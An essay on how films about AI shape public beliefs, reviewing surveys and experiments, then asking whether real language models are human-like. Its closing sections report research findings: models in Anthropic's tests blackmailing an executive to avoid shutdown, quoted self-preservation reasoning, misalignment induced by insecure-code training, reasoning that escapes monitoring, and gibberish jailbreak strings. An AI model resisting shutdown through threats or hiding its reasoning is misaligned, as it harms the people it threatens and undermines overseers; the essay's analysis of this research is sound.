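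The result for a takeover is much weaker. Of the people who found screen AI realistic, 108 out of 455 (24%) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 33 out of 175 (19%) of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance in one survey in 200 if the groups really thought alike. But a simple test on the four printed counts gives about 0.19, or roughly one survey in five, so on those counts alone the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers may have included a third category, such as people with no firm view on realism, that their table leaves out.

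The people who found screen AI realistic were also less worried about everyday harms and more optimistic about AI's future. About 54% of them thought AI could replace human jobs, compared with 69% of the others, and 45% thought it could run surveillance on people, compared with 59%. These results fit the Royal Society's concern about distraction from ordinary problems, but not the idea that people who trust films are terrified of robots.

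### Why disasters are easier to imagine

Surveys record what people believe but not how they use films when they think about the future. To study this, Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected.

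Of the 60 students interviewed, 50 brought up science fiction without being prompted. Eight students said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it on their own. The students found it easy to describe bad futures, and they used films to do it. When asked for a negative future, one said "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand like this and assumed the interviewer would know the story.

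Students described good futures briefly and vaguely. They hoped for better healthcare or safer countries, or imagined robots that would wash the dishes, and these futures looked much like the present with more convenient appliances. Only a few films, such as *Star Wars* and *Her*, provided positive examples. One student gave the usual explanation, that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an "imagination gap". They think it matters because people who can't picture a good future in any detail will find it hard to ask for one.

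Films may not be the whole cause. A catastrophe may be easier to describe than a good society, in which case people would struggle to describe a good society even if there were no films about robots. Students who knew no dystopian films would make a useful comparison, but they would be hard to find.

Hardly any of the students took the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was wholly unrealistic, while the rest typically thought it greatly exaggerated some truth. Many accepted that something like the films might happen, but only in 100 or 200 years, so they found it easy not to worry. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film, and Yudkowsky has a similar fear.

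Most of the earlier students had come across only assistants such as Siri, which some didn't regard as AI. Many of the later students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, so they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the speed of progress made the films look less far-fetched, while others thought using the tools had shown how much the films exaggerate. The change may partly reflect who took part, since the students were different in each period and were a small group from one city.

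Older surveys may not reflect what people think about AI now. Nader, Brewer and their colleagues surveyed people in 2020, when few had ever talked with a machine that answered fluently. Someone who now uses a chatbot every day might give "chatbot" as their one word for AI, and might also have a different view of whether a machine can feel.

### Films in policy circles

A film could also affect policy by influencing a few powerful people, whatever the public thinks. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied this in the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events.

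In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter argues that the films mostly hindered campaigners against autonomous weapons. Scientists had warned about these weapons years before the campaign began in 2013. Disarmament groups at first refused to help them, fearing that people would treat the subject as science fiction. Journalists were already illustrating it with Terminators. The campaigners eventually named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a choice that one veteran, Marc Garlasco, compared to advice from *Game of Thrones* about turning an insult into armour. They then tried to shift the discussion to the laws of war and human control over targets. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the speakers who mentioned science fiction were defenders of the weapons, who used it to make their opponents look hysterical.

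Campaigners have an interest in saying that films didn't inspire them, so their accounts aren't conclusive. A 2013 national survey gives Carpenter's argument some independent support. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, and asked half of them about films beforehand. Neither having seen *The Terminator* nor having just heard it mentioned made a significant difference to their support for the weapons. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for a human to be accountable for mistakes. They may have been sincere but unaware of an influence on their views, as seven of the Budapest students were.

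The best-known story about a film and AI policy is that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* "helped inspire" President Joe Biden to sign an executive order on AI in October 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. The story comes from an Associated Press report, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, in which Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote that Biden had watched the film one weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told them that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

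In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Drezner quotes the passage in full and shows how much the retellings left out. Biden had discussed AI for months with his cabinet, his science advisers, company executives and civil society groups. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Yet one outlet reported in a headline that he had apparently started taking AI seriously after seeing the film. Drezner thinks the film played a modest part at best, and that the fakes probably affected Biden more.

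Drezner's reading is better. Reed's remark suggests that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and the order also dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers, which have little to do with a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. The film may have made the danger more vivid for him, but we can't tell how much from one aide's remark.

### Correlation and cause

In Nader and colleagues' survey, people who found AI on screen realistic were also likelier to imagine loving a machine, but this doesn't show that films taught them to imagine it. People who could already imagine it may have found *Her* believable for that reason. Younger people, men, city dwellers and people with more education were also likelier to say that they could bond with an AI. If the same groups find screen AI more realistic, the two beliefs will go together even if neither causes the other. The researchers' test compared two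 answers at a time and didn't adjust for age or education.

Riek and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own study. People who enjoy technology probably watch more robot films and also like robots more. They recruited nearly half of their participants at a London event where people had dressed up to see a film whose title the organisers kept secret, and that crowd is unlikely to be typical. They also didn't ask when participants had seen each film or whether they had finished it.

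Brewer and colleagues' design is stronger because they questioned the same people twice. They recorded viewing habits in March 2020 and checked whether those habits predicted a change in attitude by the autumn, so the later attitude can't have caused the earlier viewing. They also controlled for age, education, income, politics and several other factors. Something they didn't measure could still have affected both viewing and attitudes, and 38% of the original sample didn't take part the second time. Six months is also a short time to look for a process that cultivation theory expects to take years.

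A harder problem is that people can absorb a film's ideas without watching it. One of the Budapest students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about machine takeovers from friends and online jokes. If nearly everyone has picked up the idea this way, viewers and non-viewers will give similar answers, and a survey comparing them will find no effect even if the films have changed everyone's views. Randomized studies, in which chance determines who watches what, can rule out the other explanations, but their participants will also have heard of the Terminator already.

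## What experiments show about the effect of a story

When researchers randomly choose who watches a robot film, people who already like robots are equally likely to end up in any group. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference between them afterwards comes from the film. Only a few researchers have tested fiction about machines this way, mostly with small samples. Others have tested individual elements of such fiction, such as a machine that has feelings or one that acts on its own, some with samples in the thousands.

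### Robot stories and robot films

According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a close but imperfect likeness suddenly seems eerie. Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether a story could reduce this eeriness in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). Before 75 people met a human-like robot called Telenoid, one group read a short science fiction story, another read a factual leaflet about the robot, and a third received no information. Those who read the story found Telenoid less eerie than either of the other groups did. They also thought it more human-like, and Mara and Appel's analysis suggests that this is why it seemed less eerie.

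Everyone met the same robot, so the difference in how human it seemed is fairly direct evidence that fiction can encourage anthropomorphism. However, each group had only about 25 people, and finding a robot less creepy is different from expecting it to have human motives. The explanation that the robot seemed less creepy because it seemed more human is also less secure than the main result, because random assignment determined who read the story but not who found the robot human-like. A story that put readers in a good mood might have made the robot seem both more human and less creepy.

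In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students (average age 21) to watch one of two full-length science fiction films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of what humanlike robots could do for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one.

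On a five-point scale, those who saw the robot film scored one point higher than the control group for having a clear idea. About 16 days later, the gap was still 0.97 points. But they were not clearly more willing to use a robot. The differences of 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on willingness. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link comes from random assignment, while the other two are correlations. The last is unsurprising, since someone who approves of robot care will probably accept it. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea might also put some people off, which would cancel out the benefit, or that the sample was too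 small to detect an overall effect.

A clear idea may also be wrong. The students rated whether they could name several chores in which robots could support the elderly, which is easier after watching a film about a robot helping an old man. Nobody checked whether their idea of robots had become more accurate. If Yudkowsky is right about false intuitions, a film that leaves people with a vivid, confident picture of a machine could do more harm than one that leaves them confused.

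Many researchers think stories influence people through narrative transportation, which means becoming so absorbed in a story that one loses distance from it. Appel and colleagues measured it with six statements, including "The narrative affected me emotionally". The two films scored almost the same, 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, so the robot film's effect didn't come simply from being more gripping. Students who felt more transported didn't respond differently to the robot film, though a sample of 56 would reveal only a large difference.

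People can also learn false facts from stories. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read stories containing correct and incorrect information, then used both kinds to answer a quiz about the real world. When Rapp and colleagues placed such information in a fantastic setting, readers still used it, but less than in an ordinary setting. By that reasoning, viewers may pick up more information about machines, true or false, from *Ex Machina*, whose house and company could almost exist today, than from *Westworld*, though these experiments used neither.

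### Killer robots and justified rebellion

Mentioning a film is a much weaker treatment than showing one. In Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Half the sample first answered questions about the films and series they had seen. Neither that reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

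The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if the film questions came first. Their greater opposition overall is only a correlation, because people chose what to watch. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order. A reminder of films may affect only people who have seen many of them. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will often find one that differs by chance, so another survey would need to confirm the result.

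Larger experiments with real fiction concern political rebellion. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three, with 272 adults in the first and about 700 college-age people in the other two. Some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite makes young people fight to the death, and then watched scenes from the film. A control group saw nothing. Everyone rated how far various actions against an unjust government are justified, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

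Participants in the three experiments answered on a slider from "never" to "always". Across the experiments, the average answer for armed rebellion was 27 among those who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 20 in the control group. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21, and for civil disobedience they were about the same, at 73 and 74. The seven-point difference for armed rebellion is a shift in the average answer, which stayed much closer to "never" than to "always". In Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe increases of this kind as percentage points of support, which could wrongly suggest that an extra seven people in every hundred came to favour rebellion.

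Jones and Paris also tried to find out which part of the story had this effect. In the first experiment, another dystopian series, *Divergent*, had a similar effect. In the second, some people watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, and their support for political violence didn't rise significantly. In the third, some people read and watched real news about the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand, including police using tear gas, but the news had little effect. Jones and Paris conclude that the story's lesson, that people may fight back against a wicked elite, matters more than the violence.

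The third experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest seven points higher than the news group did, but only five points higher than people who had seen nothing, and that smaller gap could be chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and so make a significant result easier to get. But the combined result for armed rebellion is strong enough to be significant on a two-tailed test as well.

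People who already knew *The Hunger Games* responded to the extract and scenes about as much as people who didn't, though the estimate is imprecise. This is limited evidence that a familiar story can still change people's minds, so someone who has known about the Terminator since childhood may still respond to another robot film.

In *Westworld*, as in *The Hunger Games*, rich people torment captives who eventually rise up. If it affects its audience in the same way, viewers may come to think that the hosts' revolt is justified, which is closer to Garland's sympathy for Ava than to fear of machines. This is a guess, because viewers may judge a machine's rebellion differently from a girl's. The political experiments also measured moral judgments, while the dispute about AI films is mostly about factual beliefs.

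### Companions, tools and machines

Fiction usually presents a machine as someone a person could know. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of presentation without a story. In the study, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge watched either no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained how a language model predicts the next word, the "tool" video described uses such as summarising text, and the "companion" video suggested that a model could genuinely connect with people.

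Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group's average was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The companion group gave higher ratings for both emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47). Ratings for bodily capacities stayed near 1 in every group. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were drawing their own conclusions from the video.

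Even after the companion video, most people rated the models near the bottom of the scale for emotion. People who watched the machine video gave ratings no lower than those of people who watched nothing. If the same holds for films, a campaign that explains how AI works may do little to reduce how much mind people see in it, though it might have more effect on people who start with higher ratings.

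Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people, and the companion video again raised the ratings. The participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. Using a machine may therefore weaken an impression created by a video. Half of Theta's answers contained contradictions, which may have contributed to the lower ratings.

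The videos made little difference to how much people relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as the chatbot about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% across all groups. A person can evidently see more mind in a chatbot without relying on it more for facts.

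In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 815 people. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The articles on each topic came in two versions that differed only in wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

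Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Researchers can use them to distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive results. On 12 of 13 measures, the data supported the hypothesis that human-like wording makes no difference, and the result on the other was inconclusive. The study can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading such language.

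These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' because the companion video made a claim about what language models are, whereas the articles presented the same facts in different words. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hou and colleagues also didn't ask whether AI can feel or have intentions, so their readers might have attributed more of a mind to AI without changing their views on jobs or safety. *Ex Machina* is more like the companion video because it shows Ava apparently feeling and planning, rather than describing an ordinary program in human terms.

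The other 97 people read excerpts from articles about severe dangers from AI, including a warning that it could soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 37 times more likely if confidence in testing had changed than if it hadn't, and the evidence for a change in views of AI's effect on society was far stronger. The results were inconclusive about whether readers had changed their minds on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is the danger skluug thinks the stories get right.

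This part of the study compared people's answers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about testing and control changed the second time, so the shift on testing could partly reflect the new questions. The readers also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor is only 2.7, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

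### Sentience and autonomy

Ava makes her own plans and, if Garland is right, has feelings. A viewer who fears her could be reacting to either trait. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 American adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They registered their predictions beforehand. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

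In the first experiment, 254 people learned either that Corion could act independently and switch itself on, or that it could do neither. The autonomous Corion, for example, turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the second, 256 other people learned either that Corion could feel or that it couldn't. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the descriptions, so that Corion had both traits, only one, or neither.

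Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy on how much mind people saw in Corion. On a scale from 0 to 100, sentience raised the average rating by about 45 points in the second experiment, while autonomy raised it by about 28 in the first. When Pauketat and colleagues varied both traits together, sentience also increased people's concern for the fair treatment of AI somewhat more than autonomy did, although both effects were small.

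Autonomy did more than sentience to make people feel threatened. It raised their ratings of how harmful AI may be in all three experiments that varied it. The increase was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, but in the fourth and largest, autonomy explained only about 0.3% of the variation in answers. Sentience raised these ratings by about half a point in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third or fourth.

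Pauketat and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this inconsistency. The second experiment didn't mention autonomy, but people assumed the sentient Corion had more of it, rating its autonomy about 37 points higher than the unfeeling one's. That assumption may have alarmed them. In the later experiments, the description specified whether Corion was autonomous, so people had less to assume. Alternatively, news about ChatGPT may have changed how people reacted to the idea of a machine with feelings.

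*Ex Machina* and *Westworld* both emphasize sentience. Caleb's task is to find out whether Ava is conscious, and the first season of *Westworld* builds up to Dolores's awakening. If viewers respond as Corion's readers did, this emphasis will mainly lead them to see a mind in the machine and care how people treat it, while any fear will come more from watching the machine act on its own. But both works combine sentience and autonomy in one character, so a viewer may conclude that the machine became dangerous because it began to feel. Such a viewer could overlook the danger of a system that makes its own plans but feels nothing.

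The experiments offer some reassurance about that mistake. In the third and fourth, people who learned that Corion had no feelings were about as worried about AI as those who learned that it did. People don't seem to treat a lack of feeling as proof of safety when the two traits are stated separately. Films seldom separate them so plainly, though HAL's calm voice comes close.

Corion also reads about the wind and harms nobody, so the small effect of its autonomy may not generalize to a machine that, like Ava, leaves a man to die. The questions about harm concerned robots and AI in general, and reading about one imaginary assistant might not change people's answers much. Before answering, everyone read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. This can't by itself explain the differences between groups, but the unfair treatment may have made people respond more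 strongly to the news that Corion could suffer. Neither trait consistently changed support for banning advanced AI. Autonomy had no effect, while sentience raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

### Whether tales of doom distract from present harms

The Royal Society worried that dramatic stories about AI distract from ordinary problems such as biased decisions. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the same complaint about stories of superintelligence. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

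Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, all about catastrophe for one group, present harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and benefits for the third. A control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

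People who read about catastrophe became more likely to think AI capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas it should have fallen if doom were a distraction from those harms. The 0.12 increase was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

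One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the same correction. The third, larger experiment found a small increase instead, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

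The experiments measured individual concern, which is narrower than what the critics were asking about. A person can worry a great deal about both extinction and biased hiring, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Stories of doom could take up that space and time even if no reader cares less about bias. The participants also answered soon after reading headlines, so the results may not apply to someone who has watched films about killer robots for 20 years. Still, anyone who says that such films make the public forget present harms now needs evidence of their own.

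### A human-like character against an alien one

None of these experiments compares a story about a human-like AI with a similar story about an alien one. Mara and Appel compared a story with a leaflet, Appel and colleagues compared a robot film with a film that had no robot, and Pauketat and colleagues varied the traits in a description without telling much of a story. A survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), found that people were more concerned about human-like and animal-like AIs, but it can't show what audiences learn from a character. These studies therefore don't test the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and skluug.

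A suitable experiment would keep the plot the same and change the character. In every version, a machine would deceive the person testing it and escape. It would have either a human face or only a voice from a metal cabinet, and its motives would be either human or alien, which gives four versions. A machine with human motives would hate its maker and long for freedom, while one with alien motives would feel no resentment and escape because the laboratory kept interrupting a calculation. A fifth group would see a story without AI. Researchers would need several stories of each kind, so that the result didn't depend on one good script. They would also have to measure transportation (how absorbed people are in a story), because an alien character might have less effect by boring people.

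The questions afterwards should test specific beliefs, since measuring general fear of AI wouldn't distinguish the two views. Participants could read about an unfamiliar system and predict whether kindness would make it loyal, whether it could be dangerous without feelings, and whether it might behave well only while someone was watching. Some questions should be about real systems whose behaviour in tests is already known, so that researchers could score the answers for accuracy.

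If Yudkowsky is right, people who saw the machine with human motives would do worse on the first two questions, because they would expect gratitude and look for anger. If skluug is right, both kinds of machine would make people more alert to deception, and the human-like one might do so more effectively because audiences find it easier to follow. Both predictions could come true, because a human-like character might teach people to expect deception while giving them the wrong idea of what causes it.

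The sample would have to be large. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is somewhat smaller than the effect of autonomy on perceived harm in Corion's first experiment. Some people would probably drop out before a follow-up months later to check whether the effect had lasted. If 38% did, as in Brewer and colleagues' survey, researchers would have to start with about 630 in each group, or roughly 3,200 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their third experiment alone, though showing people a film takes longer than showing them five headlines.

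## Whether real AI systems are human-like or alien

Whether viewers are wrong to leave *Ex Machina* expecting machines to have human motives depends on whether real machines have them. When Yudkowsky wrote about the space of possible minds in 2008, he had few capable systems to study and argued from the number of possible designs. Researchers can now examine language models, which learned most of what they know from human writing. These models are much more like people in some of the four respects than in others.

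### The comparison with a human upload

Some people in online debates about AI risk expect advanced AI to be closer to an "upload", a copy of a human mind running on a computer, than to an alien. Aliens would be strange to us because they would have evolved separately and built a separate culture. A language model has no separate culture, since it learns from what people have written.

The obvious objection is that people leave most of their thoughts unwritten, and a program might predict their words without working as they do. The usual reply is that good prediction requires some grasp of what produced the words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Anthropic's model Claude that had gone through pretraining only. The model was given the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job.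 It wrote a continuation in which David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each of them wanted and what Linda didn't know.

But a model can keep track of David's ambition without being ambitious itself, so training on human writing is better evidence that it has human concepts than that it has human motives.

The comparison also gets weaker as models learn more from rewards. After pretraining, companies reward their models for good answers and completed tasks. Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go through rewards alone, without studying any human games. Marks and colleagues think that much more of this training could make language models less like the people they learned from. They noticed no such change during 2025, though companies substantially expanded this training that year.

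A perfect upload would not necessarily be safe either. A copy of a ruthless dictator would be dangerous even though its inner workings and motives were human. Someone can therefore accept the comparison and still fear AI as much as skluug does.

### Appearance and behaviour

Chatbots have almost no appearance, but their behaviour is human-like, sometimes in ways nobody seems to have intended. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic report that Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*, and it tended to make worse decisions when it did.

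Language models also make mistakes that few adults would make. Some have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the sum was right, answered that it was wrong, then apologised and corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of gibberish that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, though they would not work on a person.

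Marks and colleagues explain both the human touches and the odd mistakes by comparing the model to an author. On their account, pretraining teaches the model to write many kinds of character, and later training settles it on one, "the Assistant", whom users talk to. The Assistant sounds human because the model learned about characters mostly from humans, and it makes strange mistakes because of the model's limitations as an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know any better. Similarly, a model that can't count letters can't write a character who counts them correctly. The theory is plausible but hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and most strange behaviour can be attributed to the model's limitations.

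In the 2024 paper that calls chatbots exotic, Shanahan also describes them as playing roles, but he emphasises how strange they are as performers. A human actor plays one version of Hamlet at a time. A language model picks each word partly by chance, so Shanahan thinks of it as playing a whole set of characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. A user can return to an earlier point, run the conversation again and get a different character. People cannot do this with each other, and Caleb cannot do it with Ava.

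Shanahan and the Anthropic researchers agree on much of this description. They differ mainly over whether to judge how human-like an AI is by the role it plays or by the system playing that role. Judging the system requires examining its internal workings.

### Inner workings

A language model is built very differently from a brain, but it could still use concepts like ours. Interpretability researchers investigate this by examining the numbers inside a model as it runs, looking for "features", which are patterns of activity that correspond to a particular idea.

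Some findings support the view that AI systems are human-like. Marks and colleagues describe features in a language model that become active when a person in a text is sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. When researchers artificially strengthened one of these features, the model's Assistant character began to behave that way too. The model thus seems to use the same concept for the people it reads about and for its own character.

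Marks and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues on models trained to write insecure code when the user hasn't asked for it. Surprisingly, such models may start to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Wang and colleagues found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that largely controlled this change and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Marks and colleagues think the training leads the model to infer what sort of character would sabotage a user's code, and then to play that character in other situations. The training doesn't have this effect if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. People draw a similar distinction between a child who bullies others and one who plays a bully in a school play.

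However, researchers may be finding only the concepts that are easiest to recognise. Marks and colleagues admit that ideas carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model develops later, which would make models look more human than they are. Labels can also mislead. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". Such a feature might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

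More recent work is more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated from preliminary checks of one model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the units he examined had one main function, though many also had minor related ones. Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers reacted more calmly. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it important work but warns that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%. Even if the estimate is right, someone could know what each unit does and still misunderstand what the model does as a whole.

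In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to translate a model's internal activity into English. They trained one copy of the model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from that description. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the pattern, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions were readable and often informative, and could reveal, for example, that a model had guessed a user's occupation.

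This is evidence that English can express much of what happens inside a model. But a translator that produces only English will make any mind sound somewhat human, and it will omit or distort whatever has no English equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't directly train the system to be faithful, so they checked its findings with other methods.

Nobody yet has a complete account of a large model's inner workings, and producing one is no longer the leading teams' main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, and now concentrates on work that can improve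 safety within about 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. People also think silently, so this doesn't necessarily make models alien. But it removes the easiest way to check whether their reasoning is human-like, and a model's unwritten reasoning could become less human-like while the model sounds as human as before.

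### The blackmail tests

Critics think films mislead most about machines' motives, but a set of tests from 2025 seemed to show a machine with a very human one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 was monitoring the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The model discovered that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

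Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies on scenarios of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle as often as Claude did, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had given the models a goal, a threat and a secret to exploit, so these rates don't show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour there. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

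The tests are therefore partly fiction themselves. But while Garland decided what Ava would do in *Ex Machina*, Anthropic's researchers wrote only the situation, and the model's output determined how it ended.

The models' written reasoning sounds more like HAL than like Dolores. In one version, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It reasoned that blackmail was an ethical grey area, but that "being decommissioned would permanently end" its ability to serve those interests. Avoiding shutdown for this reason is an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described. But an AI in a story would make the same argument, so the words alone can't show whether the model worked it out or was imitating a fictional character.

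Shanahan treats a simple chatbot's talk of self-preservation as role play, but he says the difference between playing a role and acting in earnest narrows once a system can use tools, because the emails it sends are real. A real person in Kyle's position would have to deal with the threat whichever explanation was right, but researchers who want to prevent another one need to know where the behaviour came from.

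### What Anthropic found and what it inferred

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses tools. They think that because safety training gave the model little guidance for such situations, it treats the scene as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

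Researchers tested this idea by changing the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had evidently tied good behaviour to a particular character, though imperfectly, since the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. If a machine had a fixed drive to survive or win, changing its name should not affect its behaviour.

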